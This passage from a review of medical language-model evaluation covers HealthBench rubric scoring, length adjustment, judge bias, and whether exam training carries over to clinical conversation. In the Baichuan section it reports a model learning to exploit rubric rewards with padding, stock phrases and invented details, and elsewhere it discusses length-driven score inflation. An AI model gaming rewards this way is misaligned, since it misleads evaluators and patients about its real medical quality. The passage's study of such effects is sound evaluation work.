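The wording of each criterion matters more when there are so few. Many criteria award full points for "at least one of the following", while others require "all of the following". Dixit and Hosseini split these into separate criteria that shared the original points, then had the same judge mark the same replies again. For 52 of the 219 "at least one" criteria, the reply had received full points for meeting exactly one listed item. Splitting these criteria lowered scores on the affected conversations by 8 to 16 points. Splitting the "all of" criteria raised scores on the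 affected conversations by about 19 points, because partial answers now earned some points.

Across the whole test, the effects partly offset each other. Six models lost between 0.6 and 2.9 points each, their ranking stayed the same, and none of the 15 gaps between pairs changed significantly. This is reassuring for measuring gains from training, because a badly worded criterion distorts the scores before and after training in much the same way. It would distort the gain only if training changed how often the model gives partial answers.

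### Why longer replies score higher

A longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, much as a longer list earned more reward in Taveekitworachai and colleagues' experiments, and an extra paragraph seldom triggers a penalty. HealthBench Professional corrects for length with a formula given in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model with 31 billion parameters:

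adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

The score here runs from 0 to 1, and c is 0.0000294. On the usual 100-point scale, every 500 characters beyond 2,000 lowers the score by about 1.5 points. The KMed report applies the same formula to HealthBench Hard with a larger c of 0.0000784, which raises the deduction to 3.9 points. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of health tests, also uses the adjusted score for HealthBench Professional.

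The adjustment can reverse a ranking. The adjusted scores and approximate lengths below come from the KMed report, and the unadjusted scores are calculated from the formula.

| Test and model | Average length (characters) | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: KMed-31B | 4,100 | about 42 | 25.3 |
| Hard: GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,700 | about 39 | 41.2 |
| Professional: KMed-31B | 4,400 | about 50 | 43.1 |
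| Professional: GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,100 | about 62 | 59.1 |

On HealthBench Hard, the medical model scored about 3 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the adjustment and 16 points lower after it. KMed's developers say their training did not explicitly limit the length of replies.

The formula also raises the scores of replies shorter than 2,000 characters, by up to 5.9 points on Professional and 15.7 on Hard, so a model could gain points just by giving shorter replies. A gain that appears both with and without the length adjustment is the best evidence of real improvement.

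Length is a particular concern for exam-trained models because the training method affects how much they write. In Taveekitworachai and colleagues' study, the SFT-trained copy wrote far more per exam question than the RL-trained copy. If this difference carried over to conversations, the two copies could get different HealthBench scores even with the same medical knowledge.

### The same replies under different judges

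Ren and colleagues showed that a HealthBench score can depend heavily on which model grades the replies. They collected replies to 500 HealthBench conversations from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, AlphaMed's base model. GPT-4.1 scored the replies 24.7 out of 100, while the smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored the same replies 42.0.

That 17-point difference is bigger than most gains from training. A research team that scored the base model with one judge and the trained model with the other could report a large improvement where there was none. Readers can't always tell which judge was used. The UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench*, a re-implementation of the test, lets each user choose the judge model.

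Stronger judges seem to differ less. *Health-SCORE* (2026) had both GPT-4.1 and o3 score the same GPT-5 replies, and their scores were within a point of each other on all five axes. For accuracy, for example, GPT-4.1 gave 64.4 and o3 gave 65.0. However, both judges come from OpenAI, so they may share preferences.

A judge's preferences are a greater problem when developers have also used a judge model for training. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained several copies of a model, using rubric scores from a different judge as the reward for each copy. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GLM-5.3 Flash, a model from another developer, then scored the copies' replies to 3,931 English HealthBench conversations.

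| Judge during training | Marked by GPT-4o mini | Marked by GLM-5.3 Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | −0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | −1.19 |
| Qwen3 235B | 30.95 | 29.00 | −1.95 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | −3.09 |
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | −5.07 |

GPT-4o mini scored the copies trained with DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o equally, but GLM-5.3 Flash scored them almost 5 points apart. The copies trained with OpenAI judges lost the most points when another company's model did the grading. They had probably learned some habits that OpenAI's models score more highly than other judges do.

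Models trained on exam answer keys don't learn a judge's preferences, so this bias should affect them less. But when a study compares exam training with rubric training, it will tend to exaggerate the benefit of rubric training by a few points if the final judge is related to the one that supplied the rubric rewards.

### Scores that share a name but not a method

Some studies report "HealthBench" scores after changing much more than the judge. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) describes training a medical model that looks up documents before answering. It reports a score of 70.2 for GPT-4o, which scores about 32 on OpenAI's own version of the test.

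They give three reasons for the difference. Their models could search medical guidelines and research abstracts, while OpenAI tests models without search. GPT-5.5 did the marking, using a five-part rubric that the researchers wrote. The researchers also used 1,000 of the 5,000 conversations. They report a separate score for safety, which is not one of HealthBench's five axes.

Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 42.3 in this set-up, so it has published HealthBench scores of 24.7, 42.0 and 42.3. The last two are close only by coincidence, since they come from different judges, rubrics and sources of information. Chen, Zhang and Cai point out that comparisons within the *MedAgent-R1* study are still useful because all versions of their own model were tested under identical conditions.

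Models may also have been trained on HealthBench material. OpenAI has put the conversations and rubrics online, and McKinney and colleagues warn that public test questions can end up in training data. When reviewers for *Nature Medicine* raised the same concern, Vishwanath and colleagues replied that they could not rule it out for any model they had tested. Neither the reviewers nor Vishwanath and colleagues measured the size of the effect. It should largely cancel out when comparing one base model before and after exam training, because both versions learned from the same pretraining text. The exception is if the new training data include HealthBench material.

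### Serious errors that leave the score unchanged

A rubric can penalise only the errors that its writers anticipated. If Reply 2 had recommended ten times the normal dose of nitrofurantoin, it would still have scored 67%, because none of the four criteria in the invented rubric mentions the dose.

To test this systematically, Farrow and colleagues had o3 answer medical questions, then had another model insert a single error into each answer, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or a false reassurance about chest pain, and leave the rest unchanged. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs of answers, and in 80.3% of their reviews they concluded that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Two reviewers looked at each pair, and they agreed on 69% of the pairs.

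A tie was the most common result on all three rubric tests that Farrow and colleagues used. They summarised the results with this measure:

discrimination = share of pairs where the original scored higher + half the share of ties

A value of 1 means the original always scored higher, and 0.5 is chance. HealthBench reached 0.599, so the original answer won only about 20 percentage points more often than the answer with the error. HealthBench Professional was close to chance, probably because it has so few criteria. Two other judges, from Google and the Chinese developer Z.ai, also gave ties more often than any other result on the HealthBench pairs, so the problem lies mainly in the rubrics and not in one judge.

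Rubrics often caught bad treatment advice and failures to send a patient for urgent care, errors that their writers can foresee. They were poor at catching wrong doses and numerical thresholds, even though the clinical reviewers agreed strongly that these errors matter. Dixit and Hosseini's results suggest that rubrics often omit criteria they need. For 89% of HealthBench Professional conversations, most of their five judge models found that the rubric lacked a criterion the question called for.

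Checking each claim against search results found many of the errors that the rubric missed. Farrow and colleagues tested this on 380 pairs of answers that the rubric had scored as ties. The checker picked out the false claim in 88.7% of the pairs and marked it as unsupported in 87.5% of those cases. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, but nobody verified whether those were real mistakes. For now, a higher rubric score shows that a model covers more of the expected points, but it is weak evidence that the model makes fewer dangerous mistakes. A model that writes more after training could easily cover more points and also make more dangerous mistakes.

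### How large a gain has to be

Researchers have not agreed on how large a difference between two models must be to be meaningful. McKinney and colleagues write that acceptable values for many measures are still being worked out. They recommend deciding in advance what difference would matter clinically, testing both models on the same cases, repeating each run and reporting confidence intervals. The figures in this section allow a rough estimate of the smallest meaningful difference.

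Ren and colleagues give a standard deviation of about 1.6 points for their GPT-4.1 score on 500 conversations. If this describes the uncertainty in the average, then two scores on n conversations can differ through chance by up to

1.96 × √2 × 1.6 × √(500 ÷ n)

in 95% of comparisons between equally good models.

| Conversations | Difference that chance can produce |
|---|---|
| 500 | 4.4 points |
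| 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 5,000 (full HealthBench) | 1.4 points |

An interval published by Chen, Zhang and Cai fits this estimate. They compared two versions of their model on 1,000 conversations and found a difference of 13.2 points, plus or minus about 2.7. Using the same conversations for both models usually narrows the interval, because a hard conversation tends to lower both scores.

Suppose the same judge, with the same instructions, scores one model on all 5,000 conversations before and after exam training. A gain below about 1.5 points could easily be chance. A gain of 2 to 5 points probably reflects a real change in the replies, but that change could be greater length or a closer fit to the judge's taste. A gain above 5 points is good evidence of better replies if it remains after adjusting for length and with a capable judge from another company. On 500 conversations, or HealthBench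 Professional's 525, a gain should be closer to 10 points to deserve the same confidence.

These limits apply to two particular models. Showing that a training method caused the gain also requires several training runs, because two copies of a model can perform differently after the same training. This apparently happened in Taveekitworachai and colleagues' study. If the judge, the rubric or the access to search changes between the two measurements, even a gain of 15 points is not reliable evidence about the training.

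## How medical reasoning models score on HealthBench and other open-ended tests

Developers now often publish both exam scores and rubric scores for their models, and the two mostly don't rise together. Some of the models with the best exam scores do poorly on open-ended tests, and the medical models that do especially well on those tests had been trained with rubrics.

### One group of models, two rankings

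In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 language models on 30 public medical benchmarks. A program can check answers on 19 of them, including multiple-choice exams and medical calculations. The other 11, including HealthBench, are open-ended. Judge models grade these, usually GPT-5 mini paired with a model from Google or xAI. Only twelve of the stronger models took the open-ended tests.

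Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first on the checkable tests and eighth of twelve models on the open-ended ones. The table shows ten of the twelve models, with their ranks among those ten in brackets.

| Model | Win rate, checkable tests | Win rate, open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.663 (1) | 0.471 (8) |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.640 (2) | 0.624 (2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.626 (3) | 0.500 (6) |
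| GPT-5.2 | 0.624 (4) | 0.639 (1) |
| GLM 4.7 | 0.620 (5) | 0.452 (9) |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 (6) | 0.516 (5) |
| Baichuan-M3 235B (medical) | 0.598 (7) | 0.568 (3) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.587 (8) | 0.551 (4) |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 0.564 (9) | 0.413 (10) |
| Baichuan-M2 32B (medical) | 0.558 (10) | 0.476 (7) |

A win rate is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, so 0.5 is average. Warner and colleagues take a weighted average of win rates across benchmarks, which lets them combine accuracy percentages, ratings and rubric scores that have no common scale. Even the best models stay well below 1, probably because two models often tie on a question when both are right or both are wrong.

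A model's win rates on the checkable and open-ended tests can't be compared directly because its opponents differ. On the checkable tests, it competes with dozens of models, many of them small. The twelve models' win rates on the open-ended tests average exactly 0.5, as they would if those models competed only with one another. Baichuan-M2's drop from 0.558 on the checkable tests to 0.476 on the open-ended tests therefore reflects stronger opponents.

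For these ten models, the rank correlation between the checkable and open-ended tests (1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones) is only 0.24. The two missing models, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 8B, did badly on the open-ended tests. If they also ranked last of the twelve on the checkable tests, the correlation would be about 0.55. It would probably be higher still across all 61 models, since very weak models tend to do badly on everything. But among models that a hospital might consider using, the checkable tests are a poor guide to performance on the open-ended ones.

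Some of the changes in ranking may come from the models used as judges. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, graded HealthBench alone and helped grade nearly all the open-ended tests, and two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B, moved up. That can't be the whole explanation, because both Baichuan models also moved up, and Gemini fell even though a Google model was often the second judge.

### How Baichuan trained its medical models

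The Chinese company Baichuan makes Baichuan-M2 and Baichuan-M3. M3 was level with Qwen3 235B Thinking, the general model it is built on, on the checkable tests, but scored higher on the open-ended tests (0.568 to 0.516). M2 was level with Qwen3 30B Thinking, a general model of similar size, on the checkable tests and also scored higher on the open-ended tests (0.476 to 0.413).

This could look like evidence that medical reasoning training pays off in conversation more than in exams. The difficulty is that exam answers were only part of the training. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes five stages:

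1. The model reads medical textbooks, guidelines and anonymised patient records, mixed with general and mathematical text so that it keeps its other skills.
2. It imitates 2 million worked examples, about a fifth of them medical.
3. It does RL on questions with one checkable answer, from medicine, mathematics and programming.
4. It does RL on open-ended medical questions, with a rubric supplying the reward.
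5. It does RL in conversations with a simulated patient, again with rubric rewards.

Only stage 3 resembles AlphaMed's exam training. After it, Baichuan found clear gains on complex diagnosis and treatment questions and smaller ones on medical knowledge questions, the opposite of what Thapa and colleagues found. Baichuan kept only questions that require reasoning for this stage, which may explain part of the difference.

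For stage 4, Baichuan trained a separate model to write a rubric for each question, starting from criteria that medical experts had selected and weighted between −10 and +10. Replies soon grew long, so Baichuan added a bonus for shorter ones, equal to 4 ÷ √length, with length measured in tokens. The bonus is 0.2 for a 400-token reply and 0.1 for a 1,600-token reply, which matters because rubric rewards run from 0 to 1. The model being trained earns the bonus only when its replies already score well.

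M3's developers trained separate experts for different tasks and then merged them into one model. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) gives the rubric reward as

reward = (points for all criteria met − total of the negative points) ÷ total of all points, ignoring signs

The invented rubric for the pregnant woman's message had criteria worth +7, +5, +3 and −8. Reply 1, which also recommended ciprofloxacin, would earn a reward of (2 + 8) ÷ 23 = 0.43, and Reply 2 would earn (10 + 8) ÷ 23 = 0.78. HealthBench's formula gave them 13% and 67%. The reward therefore rescales the test's marking scheme, using the same range of weights and a judge model that also answers yes or no to each criterion.

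Baichuan found that M2 had learned to exploit its rubrics with padding, defensive stock phrases and invented details. For M3, it therefore added criteria as new tricks appeared and penalized claims that a search of medical sources can't support. The penalty is multiplied by a factor that stays near 0 while the rubric reward is below 0.75 and approaches 1 above 0.95. For Reply 2 the factor would be about 0.03, so a tenfold overdose in that reply would barely lower its reward. Baichuan reasons that strict penalties early in training teach a model to say as little as possible.

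According to the companies' own reports, M2 scored 34.7 on HealthBench-Hard and M3 scored 44.4. Both models were trained on tasks very similar to the test, so their lead on open-ended tests is comparable to the lead that multiple-choice training gives on MedQA. These results show that training on a format improves performance on that format, but not whether training on exam questions alone would have improved open-ended scores.

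### Exam-trained models on HealthBench

A direct test of whether exam training carries over to open-ended practice would compare a model trained mainly on exam questions with its base model, using the same HealthBench conversations and the same judge. We found no such comparison, though one may exist.

| Model | Medical training | HealthBench score | Judge | Base model's score in the same comparison |
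|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | Free-response questions made from exam items | Hard: 0.0 | GPT-4.1 | None |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Broad medical training | Hard: 0.0 | GPT-4.1 | None |
| MedGemma 27B | Broad medical training | Hard: 21.8; Professional: 40.6 | GPT-5 mini | None |
| AlphaMed, m1, MedReason, Fleming-R1 | Mainly exam-style questions | None known | | |

HuatuoGPT-o1's zero on HealthBench Hard is weak evidence about the effect of its training, because reported averages stop at zero and even GPT-4o scored 0.0. Its base model, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, might also have scored zero, in which case the training could have improved or worsened the replies without changing the score. Ren and colleagues report a score of 24.7 for the base model, graded by GPT-4.1, but they used a sample of the full HealthBench, so that result doesn't show how the base model would score on Hard.

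Developers of exam-trained models have mostly tested them on more exams. *Fleming-R1* (2025), a paper on another medical reasoning model, evaluates it on MedQA, MedMCQA, MedXpertQA and similar sets. One of its tests has 21 options per question, including "none of the above".

NAVER, the South Korean company behind KMed-31B, used RL to train four specialist copies of Google's Gemma 4 31B. One was trained on multiple-choice MedMCQA items, one on MedQA items without their options, one on diagnosing published cases, and one on simulated consultations marked with rubrics. HealthBench scores for the first two would show whether training on exam questions carries over to open-ended tests for that model, but the *KMed-31B Technical Report* gives only the best score that any specialist reached on each test. On HealthBench, the consultation specialist scored highest, with 46.0 on Hard and 59.6 on Professional,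 compared with 23.0 and 37.9 for the starting model.

The same figures suggest that exam training helps strong models less. On four multiple-choice medical tests, the best specialist beat the starting model by 1.0 to 2.8 points. AlphaMed had gained 15.5 points on MedQA, but it started from a much weaker model. Gemma 4 31B already scored 93.1% on that test.

The missing comparison would take little work for AlphaMed, since Taveekitworachai and colleagues have already tested it against its base model on other questions. Their results don't support a confident prediction. AlphaMed did much worse than its base model on short answers, while their own copy, trained on the same questions as AlphaMed, did slightly better than the base model.

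### From rubrics to exams

The evidence is better on transfer in the opposite direction, from rubric-based training to multiple-choice questions. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning with rubrics to train Qwen3 4B Instruct, a small general model. The model's score on HealthBench-Hard rose from 6.3 to 39.0 with GPT-4.1 as the judge. It also gained 17.4 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, although the training reward never involved picking an option.

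Rubric RL on 5,166 prompts was the only training added to the starting model. About 90% of the prompts come from medical collections, and the rest are general chat and instruction-following. Three language models each proposed criteria for a prompt, and a fourth kept only those that all three suggested. A judge model gave each criterion +1 if the reply covered it correctly, 0 if the reply left it out and −1 if the reply got it wrong. A reply that leaves out the advice to get a urine test therefore scores higher on that criterion than one that tells the pregnant woman she doesn't need one.

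Each part of the method raised the HealthBench-Hard score. Rubrics from a single language model gave scores of 23.6 to 26.0, the agreed rubrics raised the score to 32.7, and negative marks raised it to 36.4. Adding a second judge, which compared replies directly when all eight in a group had the same reward, raised it to 39.0.

Zhu and colleagues also trained the larger Qwen3 32B on the same prompts. The five-test medical average in the table is calculated from their separate scores on MedXpertQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, the medical part of MMLU and a multiple-choice diagnosis test.

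| Test | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 6.3 → 39.0 | 9.5 → 33.2 |
| Average of five medical tests with answer choices | 53.9 → 54.3 | 59.4 → 58.8 |
| MedXpertQA alone | 16.6 → 17.0 | 22.4 → 17.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.0 → 59.4 | 56.3 → 61.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.3 → 74.7 | 87.3 → 88.0 |

Medical exam scores hardly changed. With HealthBench-Hard as the trained format and the five medical tests as the untrained one, the transfer ratio is about 0.01 for the small model and −0.03 for the large one. Zhu and colleagues report that the small model's medical average rose from 46.0 to 51.8, but that average includes HealthBench-Hard, which accounts for 94% of the rise.

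The GPQA gain needs another explanation, and it doesn't look like chance, because all seven versions of the small model that Zhu and colleagues trained beat the starting model on GPQA, by between 3 and 17 points. The prompts may be one cause. In a training example they reproduce, the question asks for the neutron dose rate one foot from a source, and one grading criterion is that the answer gives 2.14 mrem per hour. So some of the supposedly open-ended practice was ordinary science calculation with a checkable answer. The model also wrote long replies, averaging about 4,500 tokens by the end of training, and writing out more working helps on calculations. Longer working can't supply medical facts that a 4-billion-parameter model never stored, which would explain why scores on the medical exams didn't improve.

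On HealthBench, the trained 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than GPT-5 mini (37.7), Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.0) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (10.6) with the same judge. On MedXpertQA, it scored 17, while those three scored between 37 and 46. It seems unlikely that the small model gives better medical advice than all three. More likely, it learned to cover the kind of points that rubrics list.

NAVER's experiments show that reply length can account for much of a HealthBench score. Its researchers compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward for the consultation specialist. When the judge marked every criterion separately, as in the training by Zhu and colleagues, the specialist scored 56.2 on HealthBench-Hard. When the judge read the rubric and gave one overall rating, it scored 50.5. But the first method roughly doubled the length of the replies, and after the length correction its score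 was 3.8, compared with 31.9 for the second. The correction also shrinks KMed-31B's own gain from training. For the version that answers without reasoning first, the gain over the starting model falls from 18.9 points to 6.8 on Hard and from 12.3 to 8.9 on Professional.

Training on HealthBench's own material also works. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) describes training Qwen3 32B on the easier HealthBench conversations, with the model's marks for its own replies as the reward. The trained model beat OpenAI's o3 on HealthBench-Hard. It had not seen the hard conversations before, but it had trained on the same style of question and marking.

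Other rubric-trained medical models also score much better on HealthBench-Hard than on difficult exams. In *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Shanzhi-M1 from Qwen3 32B with a reward model that scores replies on several medical dimensions. They report 62.7 on the full HealthBench and 44.7 on Hard, improvements of 45% and 85% over the base model, which implies base scores of about 43 and 24. Zhu and colleagues measured the same base model at 9.5 on Hard, so gains reported in different papers can't safely be compared, even when the base model is the same.

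The table compares these models with Gemma 4 31B, the general model KMed was trained from. An asterisk marks a figure reported by the model's developer. NAVER measured the other figures, using GPT-5 mini as the HealthBench judge and applying no length correction. All the models reason before answering.

| Model | HealthBench-Hard | HealthBench Professional | MedXpertQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
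| Gemma 4 31B (general) | 23.8 | 42.0 | 58.6% | 94.4% |
| KMed-31B | 51.5 | 59.2 | 58.6% | 94.4% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | 34.7* | 46.6 | 27.3% | 89.3% |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | 44.4* | 48.6 | 38.7% | 93.6% |
| Baichuan-M4 | 49.7* | 55.1* | | |
| Shanzhi-M1 32B | 44.7* | 37.9 | 19.3% | 75.4% |
| Cura 1T | 36.8* | 66.2* | 60.0%* | |

Shanzhi-M1 scores far higher than Gemma on HealthBench-Hard but lower on every other test, including HealthBench Professional. Skill on one rubric-graded test may therefore not carry over fully to another, although the different judges make this uncertain. Cura 1T scores well on both HealthBench Professional and MedXpertQA, but its developers used feedback from HealthBench and MedXpertQA to choose its training data.

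KMed-31B more than doubled its base model's HealthBench-Hard score while its exam scores stayed within 0.3 points. When NAVER first trained Gemma to imitate good consultation replies, its accuracy when answering without reasoning fell by 5.6 points on MedXpertQA and 3.2 on a set of published clinical cases, even though the training data included multiple-choice questions. NAVER avoided this loss by training specialist models separately and then merging them. The drop suggests that answering exam questions and handling consultations are substantially different skills.

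### Reasoning and HealthBench since 2025

HealthBench scores haven't risen in step with gains from general reasoning training either. In OpenAI's first results on the full test, from 2025, GPT-4o scored 32.0, while three models that reason before answering, o1, o3-mini and o3, scored 41.8, 37.8 and 59.8. OpenAI had presented o3-mini as a match for o1 in mathematics, coding and science, but it scored 4 points below o1 on HealthBench and 22 below o3. It is a small model, so it probably stored less medical knowledge, and its mathematical ability didn't make up for that.

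By November 2026, NAVER had compared more recent models, using GPT-5 mini as the judge for all of them. For models that can answer with or without reasoning first, the table gives the score without reasoning, then the score with it. Where there is only one score, it is with reasoning. None of the HealthBench scores is corrected for length.

| Model | MedXpertQA (multiple choice) | HealthBench-Hard | HealthBench Professional |
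|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.5% → 62.3% | 38.3 → 42.3 | 67.9 → 69.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.6% → 59.5% | 38.6 → 36.1 | 62.4 → 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.3% | 23.1 | 49.3 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 48.1% | 34.3 | 50.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 30.0% → 51.4% | 21.3 → 23.2 | 41.4 → 46.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 35.9% → 51.1% | 27.5 → 29.2 | 44.5 → 52.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 34.0% → 44.0% | 26.7 → 35.6 | 41.8 → 46.9 |
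| Gemma 4 31B | 53.9% → 58.6% | 23.0 → 23.8 | 37.9 → 42.0 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 38.6% | 28.5 | 51.8 |

Six models have scores with reasoning on and off. Switching it on doesn't change a model's stored knowledge, so comparing the scores helps isolate the effect of reasoning. On average, reasoning added 10.0 points on the MedXpertQA exam, 4.6 on HealthBench Professional and 2.5 on HealthBench-Hard. GLM-5.2 gained 21 points on MedXpertQA and 2 on HealthBench-Hard, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained 7 on MedXpertQA and lost 2 on HealthBench-Hard. Reasoning seems to help much more with choosing an answer than with deciding what to tell a patient or colleague. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, however, so the averages show the direction of the difference better than its size.

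Comparing the nine models with one another leads to the same conclusion. With reasoning on, the rank correlation of MedXpertQA is −0.07 with HealthBench-Hard and 0.17 with HealthBench Professional. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the best exam score and the lowest score on HealthBench-Hard, much as its predecessor did in the rankings by Warner and colleagues. With only nine models, this comparison could easily miss a moderate relationship. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are among the top three on all three tests, so a model can do well on both exams and open-ended tests.

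These figures also can't be used to measure progress since 2025. *Baichuan-M2* lists GPT-5 at 46.2 on HealthBench-Hard, above every general model in the table, but NAVER used a different judge. Newer models may also write shorter replies. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Opus 5 by 0.3 points on HealthBench-Hard, but by about 9 after the length correction. The comparison leaves out OpenAI's newer GPT-6 models. The scores also don't show that models have overtaken the physicians who averaged 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, because OpenAI used GPT-5.4 as the judge for that test.

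## Clinical skills that exam questions do not test

An exam question includes every relevant fact and involves no patient. When a pregnant woman writes that it burns when she urinates, the model has to find out whether she has a fever, decide whether she needs care today, and explain its answer so that she acts on it. Overall HealthBench scores combine these three skills with many others. HealthBench's scores by theme separate them a little, and a few other studies test them one at a time.

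### HealthBench by theme

Each HealthBench theme covers one kind of conversation, and each axis covers one kind of marking criterion. *Doctor-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores by theme and by axis for many models. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) adds scores for AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results, and *MedPsy* (2026) adds scores for a medical model with 4 billion parameters.

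| Theme | HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | AI Overviews (2026) | MedPsy 4B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for missing context | 10.9 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 35.2 | |
| Emergency referrals | 34.2 | 54.0 | 63.2 | 62.0 | 81.7 |
| Matching language to the reader | 17.7 | 37.0 | 57.1 | 39.3 | 79.3 |
| Whole test | 16.3 | 31.2 | 46.4 | | |

The last two columns can't be compared with the others, because a different judge model marked MedPsy's replies and the AI Overviews study counted only the criteria for accuracy and completeness. Within each column, however, emergency referrals score highest of the three themes. Asking for context scores lowest wherever there is a figure, and it was GPT-4.1's weakest of all seven themes.

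Some other rows in the table by Lai and colleagues can't be right. For example, Baichuan-M2 has an overall score of 33.2, although none of its seven theme scores is above 28.2.

Models already write clearly. GPT-5 earned 62.5% of the points for communication quality, its best axis, and 44.7% for accuracy, its worst.

In the same study, GPT-4.1 answered 89% of MedQA questions correctly and earned 21.8% of the rubric points for questioning. The difference between these scores does not measure how far its questioning lags, because they count different things and even specialists fall far short of full marks on a rubric. Testing a model on the same cases twice, once with all the facts and once without, is a fairer measure.

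### Asking for what is missing

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) cut each MedQA case down to the patient's age, sex and main complaint, but kept the question and its answer options. A second language model played the patient. It had the full record, split into single facts, and answered each question it was asked by selecting the relevant ones.

One case begins with a 40-year-old woman who has trouble falling asleep, a poor appetite and tiredness. The examinee must choose the best drug. A sleeping pill looks reasonable from these symptoms alone, but the full record adds irritability, hopelessness, poor concentration and weight loss, which suggest depression.

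Li and colleagues also converted 140 skin cases from CRAFT-MD. *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence* describes this framework as a test of whether an AI system can lead a clinical conversation, take a complete history and reach the right diagnosis. The table gives accuracy for two of their four models. All four date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are outdated, but the design still separates things that later studies treat as one.

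| What the model had | Llama 3 70B, MedQA | GPT-3.5, MedQA | Llama 3 70B, skin cases | GPT-3.5, skin cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full record | 84.7% | 55.8% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Age, sex and main complaint | 58.5% | 45.6% | 60.7% | 53.6% |
| Only the question and options | 46.3% | 36.7% | 52.9% | 29.3% |
| Age, sex and complaint, and permission to ask | 55.1% | 42.2% | 62.1% | 45.0% |
| The same, with the best questioning procedure | 60.9% | 50.2% | 72.1% | 59.3% |

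Llama 3 70B scored 26 points lower on MedQA when it was given only the opening facts of each case. It still had the answer options, so this loss is in addition to the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

Letting the models ask questions lowered their accuracy, although it should have recovered some of what they had lost. On average, they scored 11.3% lower in relative terms than when they answered immediately from the same facts. In most cases the models asked nothing. When GPT-3.5 did ask, it often repeated itself or requested information that wasn't in the record. Its accuracy rose by 5.7 points when Li and colleagues removed the repeated questions and rewrote the dialogue as a paragraph. Part of the difficulty was therefore in reading a conversation, a skill that exam practice on finished case reports does not train.

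*A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* applied the CRAFT-MD method to board examination questions. It also found that diagnostic accuracy was lower in simulated conversations than on written cases. The simulated patients had varying levels of consciousness, so the examinee sometimes had to rely on test results and examination findings instead of a history.

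Asking also includes choosing tests. MedR-Bench, which *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025) introduced, has 1,453 cases in three stages: recommending examinations, diagnosing, and planning treatment. Its developers took the cases from reports published after July 2024, which makes it less likely that the models of the time had memorised them. As Warner and colleagues describe the scoring, a judge model compares the tests that a model recommends with a reference list:

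precision = recommended tests that are on the list ÷ all recommended tests

recall = recommended tests that are on the list ÷ all tests on the list

Suppose the list for the pregnant woman contains a urine dipstick and a urine culture, and the model recommends a dipstick, a blood count and a kidney scan. Its precision is then one third and its recall one half. The five reasoning models in the original study, among them o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, had difficulty recommending examinations and planning treatment. The right examinations and treatment are harder to guess from the typical picture of a disease than the diagnosis is.

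Newer models do not clearly question patients more thoroughly. Lai and colleagues tested several models on MAQuE, a set of simulated consultations that scores the diagnosis and how much of the case the model's questions covered. GPT-5 diagnosed 67% of cases correctly and GPT-4.1 60%, but GPT-5's coverage was 29.5% and GPT-4.1's was 46.0%. The accuracy scores are all whole numbers, which suggests about 100 cases, too few to distinguish 67% from 60%. The difference in coverage is harder to attribute to chance. A model that knows more medicine can reach the right diagnosis from fewer facts, and a test that scores only the diagnosis does not measure what the model failed to ask.

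### Recognising an emergency

The HealthBench theme score for emergency referral, which looks like the models' strongest clinical skill, doesn't show how often the right advice depends on something the user hasn't said. Physicians sorted the theme's conversations into emergencies, non-emergencies, and conditional cases, where this information is missing. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) counts 453 conversations with a clear majority verdict, of which 139 were emergencies, 134 were not, and 180 were conditional.

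The pregnant woman's message belongs to the last kind. Burning alone calls for a urine test and tablets, but burning with a fever and pain over one kidney calls for hospital care the same day. A model that sent everybody to the emergency department would be right in 31% of these conversations and never miss an emergency, so the paper also measures how often a model sends conditional and non-urgent cases straight to emergency care. Because conditional cases are the largest group, a model often has to ask questions before it can judge urgency.

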